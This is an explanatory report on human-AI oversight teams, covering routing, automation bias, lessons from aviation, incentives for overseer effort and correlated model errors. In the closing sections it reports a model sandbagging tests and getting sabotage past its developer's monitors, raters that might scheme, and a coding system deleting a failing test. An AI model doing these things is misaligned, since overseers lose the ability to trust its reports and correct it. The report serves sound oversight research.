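# Designing and training human-AI teams for oversight

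## What a human-AI oversight team is

A human-AI oversight team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system that together check the work of another AI system. Organisations set up these teams because AI systems make mistakes, and much of their output is now too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. They hope that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so that each can catch some of what the other misses.

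*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes a small example of a human-AI oversight team. Participants recruited through Prolific, an online service, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate, and they could search the web. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's family of language models, had given to users. An AI model trained to check facts rated the same sentences. It split each one into its factual claims, searched for evidence on each claim, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a rating. In some rounds people judged alone; in others they saw some of the fact-checking model's output before deciding.

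Here, Gemini is the *overseen system*, the AI system whose output or behaviour somebody is checking. The human judge is the *overseer*, whose task is to judge that output and step in when it is wrong. The fact-checking model is the *AI assistant*, which helps the overseer by rating cases, flagging them or gathering evidence. The overseer and the assistant make up the team, and the overseen system is not part of it.

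The participants in this example could only attach a label, so they could not step in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it, and oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. A senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's readings of head scans and can overrule them is therefore an overseer, but a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not, because nobody assigned them the job. Gaube and colleagues treat supporting technology as optional. They also tried their framework on a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them, so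 adding a second overseer does not guarantee a second check.

Some researchers object to the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that it misleads users about what software can do, and that a term such as "supertool" makes it clearer that people stay in control. The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on military uses, considered his objection but kept the word because, in its view, a team is defined by interdependence in pursuit of a common goal. By that definition, a search-and-rescue dog can be part of a team without having equal authority, while a soldier's map cannot be part of one. The committee also thought that a human-AI team would outperform its members working alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in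 time. Shneiderman's concern is relevant to trust, since people who think of an AI assistant as a colleague may trust it as they would a colleague.

### When the assistant resembles the overseen system

If the assistant runs on the same underlying model as the overseen system, or on one with very similar training, the roles stay the same, but the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that the overseen system is right. For example, if the overseen system credits a discovery to the wrong scientist because its training text often did so, an assistant trained on that text will probably miss the error. The overseer may then take the two systems' agreement as confirmation.

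Suppose an overseen AI system writes a hundred reports, ten of which contain an error. An assistant that usually catches 80% of errors will miss about two if its weaknesses are unrelated to the system's. But if eight of the errors come from a gap in knowledge that the assistant shares, it will miss those eight, however well it does on other material.

A model similar to the one being overseen can still be somewhat useful as a checker. If it searches the web, as the assistant in the DeepMind study did, it may find evidence that the overseen system never consulted. Some errors also occur in only one run, and a second run of the same model will often avoid them. Similarity is most harmful when errors recur across runs and outside evidence is scarce, because the human overseer's own knowledge is then the only independent check.

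### Terms for success, failure and practice

A human-AI team achieves *complementarity* when it does better than the better of its two members alone. This is a stricter standard than helping the human, because the AI is often the better member. In the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checking model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several human judges was right on 80.6%. A combination of the two reached 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the model alone. Any such gain has to come from the *opportunity*, the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk of override*, the share in which the human is wrong and the AI is right, works against that gain.

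The study combined human and AI judgements by *routing* (also called hybridisation or deferral), which means deciding case by case whether the human's or the AI's judgement counts. It kept the model's ratings where the model was confident and used people's ratings for the remaining 280 sentences. In *assistance*, by contrast, the human judge sees some AI output and then makes the decision.

AI assistance can lead to *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong and the human would have judged better alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a rater is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation and comes to defer every time, so the human adds nothing. Jain and colleagues observed over-reliance when they showed people the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence. People judged better when to trust the assistant if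 they saw search results and evidence without the verdict.

*Role design* means deciding who looks at what, in which order, with what information and with what power to stop or overrule. In *joint training*, human and AI members practise on cases together before real use, so that one or both adapt to the other. In *perturbation training*, trainers deliberately disrupt the task during practice so that the team learns to adapt. An organisation can write down a role design in an afternoon, but training requires practice cases with errors that resemble those the team will face later.

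Finding such cases depends on two properties of the errors. The *visibility* of a failure is how likely a competent overseer is to notice it from what is in front of them. A report that breaks off mid-sentence is a highly visible failure, while a plausible but invented date in a report is barely visible. The *stability* of a failure is how consistently it recurs in the same form across repeated runs, settings and model versions. If an AI system errs unusually often on some describable kind of case, such as sums that mix two currencies, that description is a *failure pattern*, and overseers can practise on such cases for as long as the description stays true. Stable failures are therefore the easiest to train people for, and they are also the ones that an assistant built on the same model is most likely to repeat.

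### How people fail as overseers

People are bad at watching for rare events. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge (1983) reported in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An overseer who has just approved two hundred sound reports is poorly placed to catch a faulty one, and may not realize it. The US Federal Aviation Administration notes in *AC 120-71B* (2017), its guidance to airlines on cockpit procedures, that pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has got worse, and that lapses in quiet periods tend to go with boredom or complacency.

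Fatigue harms active work as well as passive monitoring. A tired fact-checker might open the first search result, like the answer and skip the second result, which contradicts it. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, list fatigue, overload and emergencies among the stressors that degrade performance. They add that pilots everywhere underestimate these effects, and that most believe they make decisions as well in an emergency as on an ordinary flight.

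Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without looking for evidence against it. Over-reliance, as defined above, is the bad decision that can follow. Airlines have taught crews to verify every change to the flight computer's programming, but Helmreich and colleagues report that a significant percentage of pilots observed on regular flights did not do so. Haste may explain part of this, but an unverified entry takes effect whatever the reason.

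Team members may also defer to rank. After a United Airlines flight crashed in 1978, US investigators named two human causes: the captain did not accept input from junior crew members, and the flight engineer did not press his point. An AI system holds no rank, but an overseer who has heard that it outperforms experts may similarly fail to speak up.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in how people work, which safety specialists tend to treat as a liability, is also an asset, and that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without it. An overseer who departs from the checklist may be careless, or may have noticed something the checklist doesn't cover.

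### How AI systems fail

A language model can state something false as fluently as something true. For example, it may cite a court ruling that no court issued, complete with the names of the parties, a date and a summary. Human colleagues often hesitate or become vague when they do not know enough about a subject, and other people have learned to recognize those signs. Fluent text lacks them, so an overseer may find these errors hard to notice.

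Confident error is a related but separate problem, because many arrangements use the AI's confidence to decide where a person should look. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded answers in the wrong format, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining answers that matched the most common one. This measure tracked accuracy fairly well. Even so, their published figures imply that the model was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that it made more than half of those errors, about 125, consistently enough for its rating to stand without human review.

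Skill also varies from case to case. The model comfortably beat the human judges on the full set of sentences, but on the 280 where its confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. An overseer who knew only the average would have trusted the model on the cases where people did better. This variation also makes it possible to route each case to whoever is likely to judge it better, provided that some signal, here the confidence score, shows where the weak spots are.

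The remaining failure is an error that several models share. For example, when asked what year a treaty took effect, the overseen system might wrongly give the year it was signed, and the assistant might make the same mistake. In the DeepMind results, the model's accuracy dropped faster than the human judges' accuracy as the model's confidence fell, so the model and the judges did not fail on all the same sentences. This gives some support for putting a person on the team, but it doesn't show how often two AI models make the same error.

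### Cockpits and control rooms

The practice of designing teams around their members' errors developed in aviation. Helmreich and colleagues note that accounts of its origin in the United States usually start with a workshop NASA held in 1979. Research presented there identified the human errors in most air crashes as failures of communication, decision making and leadership. The workshop used the name "cockpit resource management" for training to reduce pilot error by making better use of the people on the flight deck. United Airlines began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, modelled on a course for business managers. Some pilots derided this kind of training as "charm school". Later programmes focused on the crew as a group, changed "cockpit" to "crew" in the name, and made more use of full rehearsals in a flight simulator.

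By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues described crew resource management as a way to manage errors that will happen anyway. A crew tries to avoid an error, to catch it before it takes effect, and, if that fails, to limit the damage. Their example is a wrong waypoint in the flight computer that would steer the aircraft into the ground. A careful briefing may prevent the wrong entry, a cross-check may catch it before anyone activates it, and a crew that keeps monitoring the aircraft's position may still notice in time to turn away.

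Crews also divide the work. One pilot flies and the other monitors, a role long called "pilot not flying". The FAA changed the name to "pilot monitoring" only in *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), well after the workshop, reasoning that it makes better sense to describe pilots by what they do. Its 2017 guidance defines the role in detail. The monitoring pilot follows the aircraft's path and the state of its systems, calls out deviations, and expects the flying pilot to respond with a correction. The FAA wants each airline to specify the wording of these callouts and the conditions for taking over the controls. One condition it suggests is that the flying pilot has made no correction after two challenges.

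An overseer of an AI system can borrow much of this, including the fixed wording and the takeover rule. But the two pilots have the same training and swap roles, so the monitoring pilot knows from experience how flying goes wrong. A human overseer lacks this kind of experience, having never been a language model.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants in which automatic controls did the routine work. She argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the plant and occasionally taking over. People can watch attentively for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and knowledge of what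 the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire that knowledge, but an operator facing a sudden failure has no time to do this.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator can at best judge whether the system's decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust that check. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An AI assistant is one way to make it less impossible, since it gives the overseer evidence that a person alone could not have collected. But somebody then has to notice when the assistant is wrong, which raises the question about the alarm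 again.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies remained even though reliability and speed had improved. One of Bainbridge's remedies was that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. She also recommended practice on simulators, but noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

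That reservation mattered less for airline crews. Their instructors could build a session around a captain who dismisses a warning, because accident reports had shown that captains do this and others might well do it again. An instructor who prepares people to oversee AI has less evidence to work from. Some AI errors are so fluent that nobody has recorded them yet, and a new version of the model may stop making a familiar error and start making a different one. This leaves open what an oversight team can rehearse to prepare for an AI system's errors.

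## Theory: when two fallible judges do better together

A second judge is worth having only if it is sometimes right where the first is wrong. Suppose an overseer and an AI assistant rate the same outputs, and neither sees the other's rating. Each case then ends in one of four ways: both are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, build their analysis on the two outcomes in which the judges differ:

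opportunity = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

risk of override = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

### What a perfect router gains

An imaginary perfect router picks a right answer whenever either judge has one, so it fails only where both judges are wrong. Its accuracy is the share of cases in which both are right, plus the opportunity, plus the risk of override. The AI alone scores the share in which both are right plus the risk of override, so the perfect router beats the AI by exactly the opportunity. By the same subtraction, it beats the human by exactly the risk of override. Its lead over the better judge is the smaller of these two leads:

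gain over the better judge = min(opportunity, risk of override)

In a made-up example, a human and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 700, only the human is right on 60, only the AI is right on 160, and both are wrong on 80. The AI therefore gets 860 right and the human 760. A perfect router, which picks a correct judge whenever there is one, gets 920 right. That is 60 more than the AI alone, because the router gains only the 60 cases that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong.

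Real routers don't know who is right. When one hands a case to the human, it may replace a wrong answer with a right one or do the reverse, so

team accuracy = AI accuracy + Pr(handed over, only human right) − Pr(handed over, only AI right)

If the router in the example handed over half of the cases at random, the team would win about 30 cases and lose about 80, doing worse than the AI alone. A useful router has to find the cases where the human has the advantage.

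The ceiling of 920 applies when a team picks one of its members' answers. A team that blends its members' answers can sometimes exceed such a ceiling if a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a scan shows condition B. The radiologist gives A a 50% chance, B 45% and C 5%, while the AI gives A 5%, B 45% and C 50%. Both first choices are wrong, but the average puts B at 45% and the others at 27.5% each. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong judges favor the same answer, so their average favors it too.

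### Why accuracy alone does not decide the matter

The two scores of 860 and 760 do not determine how much the team can gain. If the human also got all 140 of the AI's errors wrong, the opportunity would be zero and a router would be pointless. If the two judges never erred on the same case, the human would be right on all 140, and a perfect router would score 1,000. If their errors were statistically independent, the human would be right on 76% of the 140, or about 106. Shi and colleagues capture this with the covariance of the two judges' errors, C:

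C = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(human wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

opportunity = Pr(human right) × Pr(AI wrong) − C

risk of override = Pr(AI right) × Pr(human wrong) − C

C is zero when the errors are independent and positive when they overlap more than they would by chance. In the example it is 0.080 − 0.24 × 0.14, or about 0.046. The overlap therefore removes 46 of the 106 cases that independent judges would have given the team.

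*Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (Steyvers et al., 2022) shows that two judges combined can outperform either alone, even if one is clearly more accurate, provided the gap in accuracy is not too large. The less correlated their judgments are, the larger the gap can be. A mediocre judge may therefore be a better partner than a good one if its errors are more unusual.

Alex Moehring of Purdue University reached a similar view from work with radiologists, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The radiologists did not allow for the fact that they and the AI tool were often looking at the same information, so they in effect counted the same evidence twice. A slightly weaker AI can sometimes make a better team if it is trained on information that the human does not have.

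An overall figure for human accuracy also doesn't show which cases the human gets right. In the example, the human is right on 700 of the 860 cases the AI gets right (81%) and on 60 of the 140 the AI gets wrong (43%). The opportunity is the AI's error rate multiplied by that 43%, so the 81% doesn't help catch the AI's errors.

Now suppose the overseer sees the AI's answers before deciding. Their accuracy rises to 90% where the AI is right and falls to 20% where it is wrong. They score 802 instead of 760, so a manager who tracks only human accuracy would see an improvement. But the opportunity, meaning the cases the overseer gets right and the AI gets wrong, drops from 60 to 28, and the best possible team score falls from 920 to 888. Shi and colleagues observed a shift in this direction with both forms of assistance they tried.

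### Learning when to defer

Machine-learning researchers call the problem of training a router *learning to defer*. Jain and colleagues cite two papers as its basis, one by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and one by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In its simplest form, the system consists of a classifier that answers and a rule that decides, from the features of the case, whether to pass it to a human. The developer looks for the classifier and the rule that minimise

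Pr(AI wrong, case kept) + Pr(human wrong, case deferred)

often with a small charge added for each use of the human's time. Without the charge, this is the same as maximising the team accuracy given above. The best rule defers whenever the human is more likely than the AI to be right on cases with those features. A developer who trains both parts together can also let the AI specialise, since it need not do well on cases that it will hand over.

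In practice, a router often has little information besides the AI's confidence. The table splits the same 1,000 cases by how confident the AI is and how often that confidence is justified.

| Type of case | Cases | Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident, usually right | 800 | 614 | 10 | 146 | 30 |
| AI unsure | 150 | 81 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
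| AI confident, usually wrong | 50 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 60 | 160 | 80 |

A router that defers to the human when the AI is unsure gains 30 correct answers and loses 9, so the team scores 881. Deferring the 50 cases on which the AI is confident but usually wrong would gain 20 more and lose 5. The router does not defer them because the AI is as confident on them as on the 800 cases it handles well. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold that defers the 50 also defers the 800, which would gain 10 correct answers and lose 146.

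The main weakness of deferral by confidence is that no human sees the answers the AI gets confidently wrong. In the DeepMind study, more than half of the model's errors were of this kind. Nobody can use these errors to improve the router unless somebody checks a sample of the confident cases. In the example, the AI is wrong on 80 of its 850 confident answers, so a hundred thorough checks would find about nine errors, enough to start looking for what they have in common.

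Jain and colleagues add that the standard formulation treats the human's accuracy as fixed, although it changes with practice and with what the assistant shows. A router fitted to novices may send cases to the wrong judge once those novices improve.

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence may capture most of the benefit of combining human and AI judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) concludes that the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and a system that assigns cases assuming constant human accuracy would not account for this.

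### Two role designs for rare failures

Many overseers are looking for rare faults in a large volume of sound work. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and 1 in 1,000 has a serious fault, so 100 are faulty. An AI assistant flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. An overseer who reads a faulty output recognises the fault 70% of the time. We assume for simplicity that the overseer never judges a sound one to be faulty.

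In one role design, the overseer reads only what the assistant flags, and the overseer's verdict is final. The assistant flags 90 faulty outputs and 4,995 sound ones, so about one in 56 of the outputs the overseer reads is faulty. The overseer recognises 63 of the 90 faults and passes the other 27. Another 10 faults get through because the assistant does not flag them, which brings the total missed to 37.

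In the alternative design, the overseer and the assistant both examine every output, and an alarm from either one stops the output pending a fuller investigation. A fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 10% × 30% = 3% of faults, so the team stops 97%.

At five minutes per output, catching the extra 34 faults increases the overseer's reading from about 424 hours to more than 8,300. Somebody also has to investigate the assistant's 4,995 false alarms, since the overseer can no longer dismiss them. Yet most of the gain comes from not letting the overseer dismiss alarms. The assistant's alarms alone would stop 90 faults, and the overseer's reading of the other 94,915 outputs adds only seven. When overseers read only flagged outputs, they spare the organisation thousands of false alarms but also dismiss 27 genuine ones. An organisation with limited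 money should therefore investigate flagged outputs more thoroughly before it pays people to read the rest.

Reading everything also makes the overseer's 70% recognition rate hard to sustain. The overseer would encounter a fault about once in 83 hours of reading, far beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit. If the rate fell to 30%, the team would still stop 93 faults, because the assistant's alarms do not need the overseer's agreement.

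The example so far assumes that the overseer and the assistant miss unrelated faults. Suppose instead that the assistant misses subtle faults that people also find difficult. The overseer still recognises 70 of the 100 faults overall, but fewer of the ten that the assistant misses.

| How many of the assistant's 10 misses the overseer recognises | Faults stopped if the overseer reads only flagged outputs | Faults stopped if either may raise the alarm |
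|---|---|---|
| 7 (unrelated misses) | 63 | 97 |
| 2 | 68 | 92 |
| 0 (complete overlap) | 70 | 90 |

Overlap between the overseer's strengths and the assistant's hurts a team in which either can flag a fault, but it helps a team in which the overseer reads only flagged outputs, because the overseer is good at confirming what the assistant has found. Overseers who only confirm flags should therefore practise on the kinds of fault that the assistant flags, and overseers who search independently should practise on the kinds that it misses.

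Random checks exposed the confident errors in the deferral example, but they would help little here because the unflagged outputs contain only ten faults, about one in 9,500. An overseer who read 5,000 of these outputs would probably find no faults and would learn very little about what the assistant misses.

### What it costs to keep a human looking

These calculations assume that the overseer tries to catch mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what an employer must pay for that effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their finding, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox: the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Careful reading changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake, so if mistakes are rare, an overseer who approves everything looks almost as good as one who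 reads every line.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the overseer sees the AI's answer and may correct it. The AI errs with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer cannot see effort, so suppose it pays an amount R for each right output. A little more effort earns the overseer R × p × q′(e) and costs c′(e), where the primes mark rates of change. The overseer stops where these are equal, so the employer has to offer

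R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

With the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this becomes R = e/p. To get the overseer to catch 70% of errors, the employer must offer 7 per right output if the AI errs once in 10 outputs, 70 if it errs once in 100, and 700 if it errs once in 1,000. The effort costs the overseer 0.245 in all three cases. Because nearly all outputs are right, the employer pays the reward on nearly every one.

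Yin and colleagues show that the cost also grows without limit, though perhaps more slowly, under more elaborate pay schemes that depend only on whether outputs are right, including spot checks against known answers and comparisons with other overseers. Their proof doesn't cover a bounty for each genuine AI error caught, because that also depends on what the AI got wrong. With one error in 1,000, a bounty of 700 would produce the same effort at an average cost of 0.49 per output. But the overseer would receive it about once in 1,400 outputs, and few people would accept a job that paid so rarely.

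Yin and colleagues instead propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer in a known share of tasks and pay the overseer a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the same example, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 14 for each correction produces the 70% catch rate at an average cost of 0.49 per task, no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own.

The model assumes that overseers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones. If the planted errors are crude, such as a date wrong by a century, overseers will learn to skim for crude errors. An organisation that could convincingly imitate failures nobody has yet noticed would already have solved much of the training problem Bainbridge described. Bonuses can also have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which dynamic bonuses improved team performance but increased mental load, so people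 completed fewer tasks.

Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that an employer might also reasonably delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Employers do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 outputs, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 2% of them. The error rate within that 2% is one in 20, so under the formula the employer needs to offer 14 instead of 700, and only on those outputs. A reliable description of a failure pattern therefore saves the employer money even before anybody trains on it.

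Conscientious people may look carefully without a bonus, but attention can decline even when nobody is shirking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity between taking care over each project and completing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises their joint output. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over a certain range a better AI lowers joint output. Underrating the AI only slows the growth in output. Accurate information about the AI would fix this problem, but not the one that Bastani and Cachon identified, in which overseers slacken because they know how rarely the AI errs.

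Overseers also need to stay competent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from dealing with AI failures and forget without practice. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share h of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, h is 50% when the AI fails once in 10 cases and 99% when it fails once in 1,000.

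This result depends on the assumption that checking a correct answer teaches nothing. *The Institutional Window* relaxes the assumption and shows that h still rises as the AI improves, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise may be small, since h goes only from about 21% to 25% over the same range if checking a correct answer teaches 30% as much. An employer would want to estimate how much workers learn from checking correct answers, relative to diagnosing failures, before returning most of the work to people.

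### Whether the human contribution vanishes

The arithmetic also supports a case against human oversight. People can add accuracy only on cases the AI gets wrong, so an AI rater that errs on 14% of cases leaves them at most 14 percentage points to add, and one that errs on 0.1% leaves at most 0.1 points. The risk that people override correct answers need not shrink with the AI's error rate. If an AI rater errs once in 1,000 cases and a human who is right on 95% decides all of them, the human would correct at most one error and introduce about fifty. That human could be useful only if an extremely selective router chose which cases they decided.

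Shi and colleagues ran into this limit when they assembled their test cases. They needed tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so they excluded those on which their screening model was more than 70% accurate. This ruled out some otherwise attractive datasets, including one on detecting hidden backdoors in code, on which AI accuracy was already about 96%. They therefore measured the opportunity on tasks chosen partly because they were hard for AI, and it would probably be smaller across oversight work in general.

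A small share of cases can still be a large number of errors. An AI rater that is wrong on 0.1% of ten million outputs makes 10,000 errors, and a human check that corrected a third of them would be valuable if each error could injure someone. How much people can contribute then depends on how accurate they are on the cases the AI still gets wrong. That accuracy may fall if better AI removes only the errors people notice, but it may hold steady if AI abilities stay as uneven as Jain and colleagues describe.

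Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, partly because a mixed team may be harder to exploit. The ceiling on the opportunity uses an error rate measured on a fixed set of cases, but training a system to satisfy an AI rater can favour outputs that the rater wrongly approves. The rater's error rate on those outputs will be higher than its tests suggested. Adding a human with different weaknesses would make it harder for training to find outputs that the team wrongly approves. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility, and training can exploit people's weaknesses too.

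They also argue that an advanced AI rater might scheme, meaning deliberately sabotage the ratings. Its test record would then be a poor guide to its error rate when the stakes were high, and a ceiling calculated from that record would be meaningless. People can sabotage a process too, but institutions have much more experience of guarding against them. This is a strong reason to want a check that does not rely on the AI rater, but it does not show that people can provide one, since an overseer who misses most honest mistakes is unlikely to do better with deliberate ones.

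Jain and colleagues' argument from human values does not depend on people being more skilful. If the question is what people want, people are the standard, and so, they say, humans are more accurate by definition. Even if people contradict themselves, and an AI good at predicting them could work out what a panel would decide without convening it, somebody would still have to compare those predictions with the decisions of real panels, and keep doing so as values change and new situations arise.

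That gives people a lasting role in writing the rules that AI raters apply and in testing whether the raters apply them properly, but not in reading thousands of flagged outputs. Whether people are useful for that reading depends on which errors the AI still makes and whether a person can see them.

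## Measurements of how visible and how stable AI failures are

An overseer can notice an error because the output looks wrong or because something else, such as a source or a second opinion, contradicts it. Fluent text rarely looks wrong, so overseers depend heavily on contradictions to notice its errors. An AI assistant can provide a useful contradiction only if it disagrees with the overseen system where that system is wrong.

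### Wrong answers that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One source was Helm, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60%. On a second leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Random choice would produce 13% agreement there, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

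When an assistant makes the same errors as the system it checks, the overseer gets fewer warnings. Suppose the system and the assistant each answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 40 questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 13. The assistant would then disagree with about 187 of the system's 200 errors. Now suppose both are wrong on 120 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on Helm. The assistant then agrees with 72 of the errors, so its disagreement alerts the overseer to only 128. Those 128 include 48 questions on which the assistant is also wrong but chooses a different answer.

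Shared origins explain part of the overlap. Two models from Meta's Llama family gave matching answers on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, probably because one is an extension of the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on more than 99%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Their regression suggests that a shared developer adds about seven percentage points to the match rate on the Hugging Face data and two on Helm. More accurate models also match more often. On Helm, the regression implies a match rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five points, less than a shared architecture does. An organisation that buys its assistant from a different developer therefore removes some of the overlap,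 but perhaps not much if both models are accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA, which takes in both how often two models err together and whether they give the same wrong answer:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for questions both get right plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for matching errors, or 0.653. The two models agree on 720 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so observed agreement is 0.792 and CAPA is 0.40. Unrelated models would score zero. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it doesn't treat two models as opposites when they slightly favor different options in a near-even choice.

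Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge 39 others by marking their free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation is partly due to better models also resembling the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, which still indicates a substantial bias.

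They also sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this increase, and switching to a different kind of architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. If the trend holds, an organisation that upgrades both the overseen system and the assistant will see fewer errors, but the assistant will be less likely to contradict those that remain.

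These are exam results, and an assistant that searches for evidence may do better, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Developers have also since replaced the models tested. Still, both studies found the same pattern in large samples, which is a reason to test each pairing of system and assistant on cases with known answers, as Kim and colleagues recommend. A human second opinion may bring more variety. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, though, so that work doesn't show whether people also share fewer errors.

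Human errors can also be hard to see, as pilots' unnoticed lapses in monitoring show. Neither Kim's group nor Goel's compared how many human errors and how many AI errors the same overseers caught. The premise that AI errors are harder to see is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one when the output is fluent and the assistant shares the system's blind spots.

### Reading the reasoning

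Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer can inspect these steps as well as the finished work. If a coding system writes that it will delete a failing test because it cannot fix the bug, the overseer can read this in the chain of thought instead of having to notice that the test is missing from the code.

The value of monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on how fully it reflects what the model is doing, and OpenAI's latest evidence is discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests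 without being detected, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good news if the flags were based on what the model did, but to the extent that they were based on what it wrote about its intentions, the drop could also mean that the writing has become less informative. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

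Some outside experts worry more about where the design of OpenAI's Astra model could lead than about Astra itself. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes the model's looped design, in which the same layers process information repeatedly before the model produces a word. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on readable reasoning. For now, overseers can treat an alarming chain of thought as useful evidence, but they should take only limited reassurance from a harmless one.

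### Systems that recognise a test

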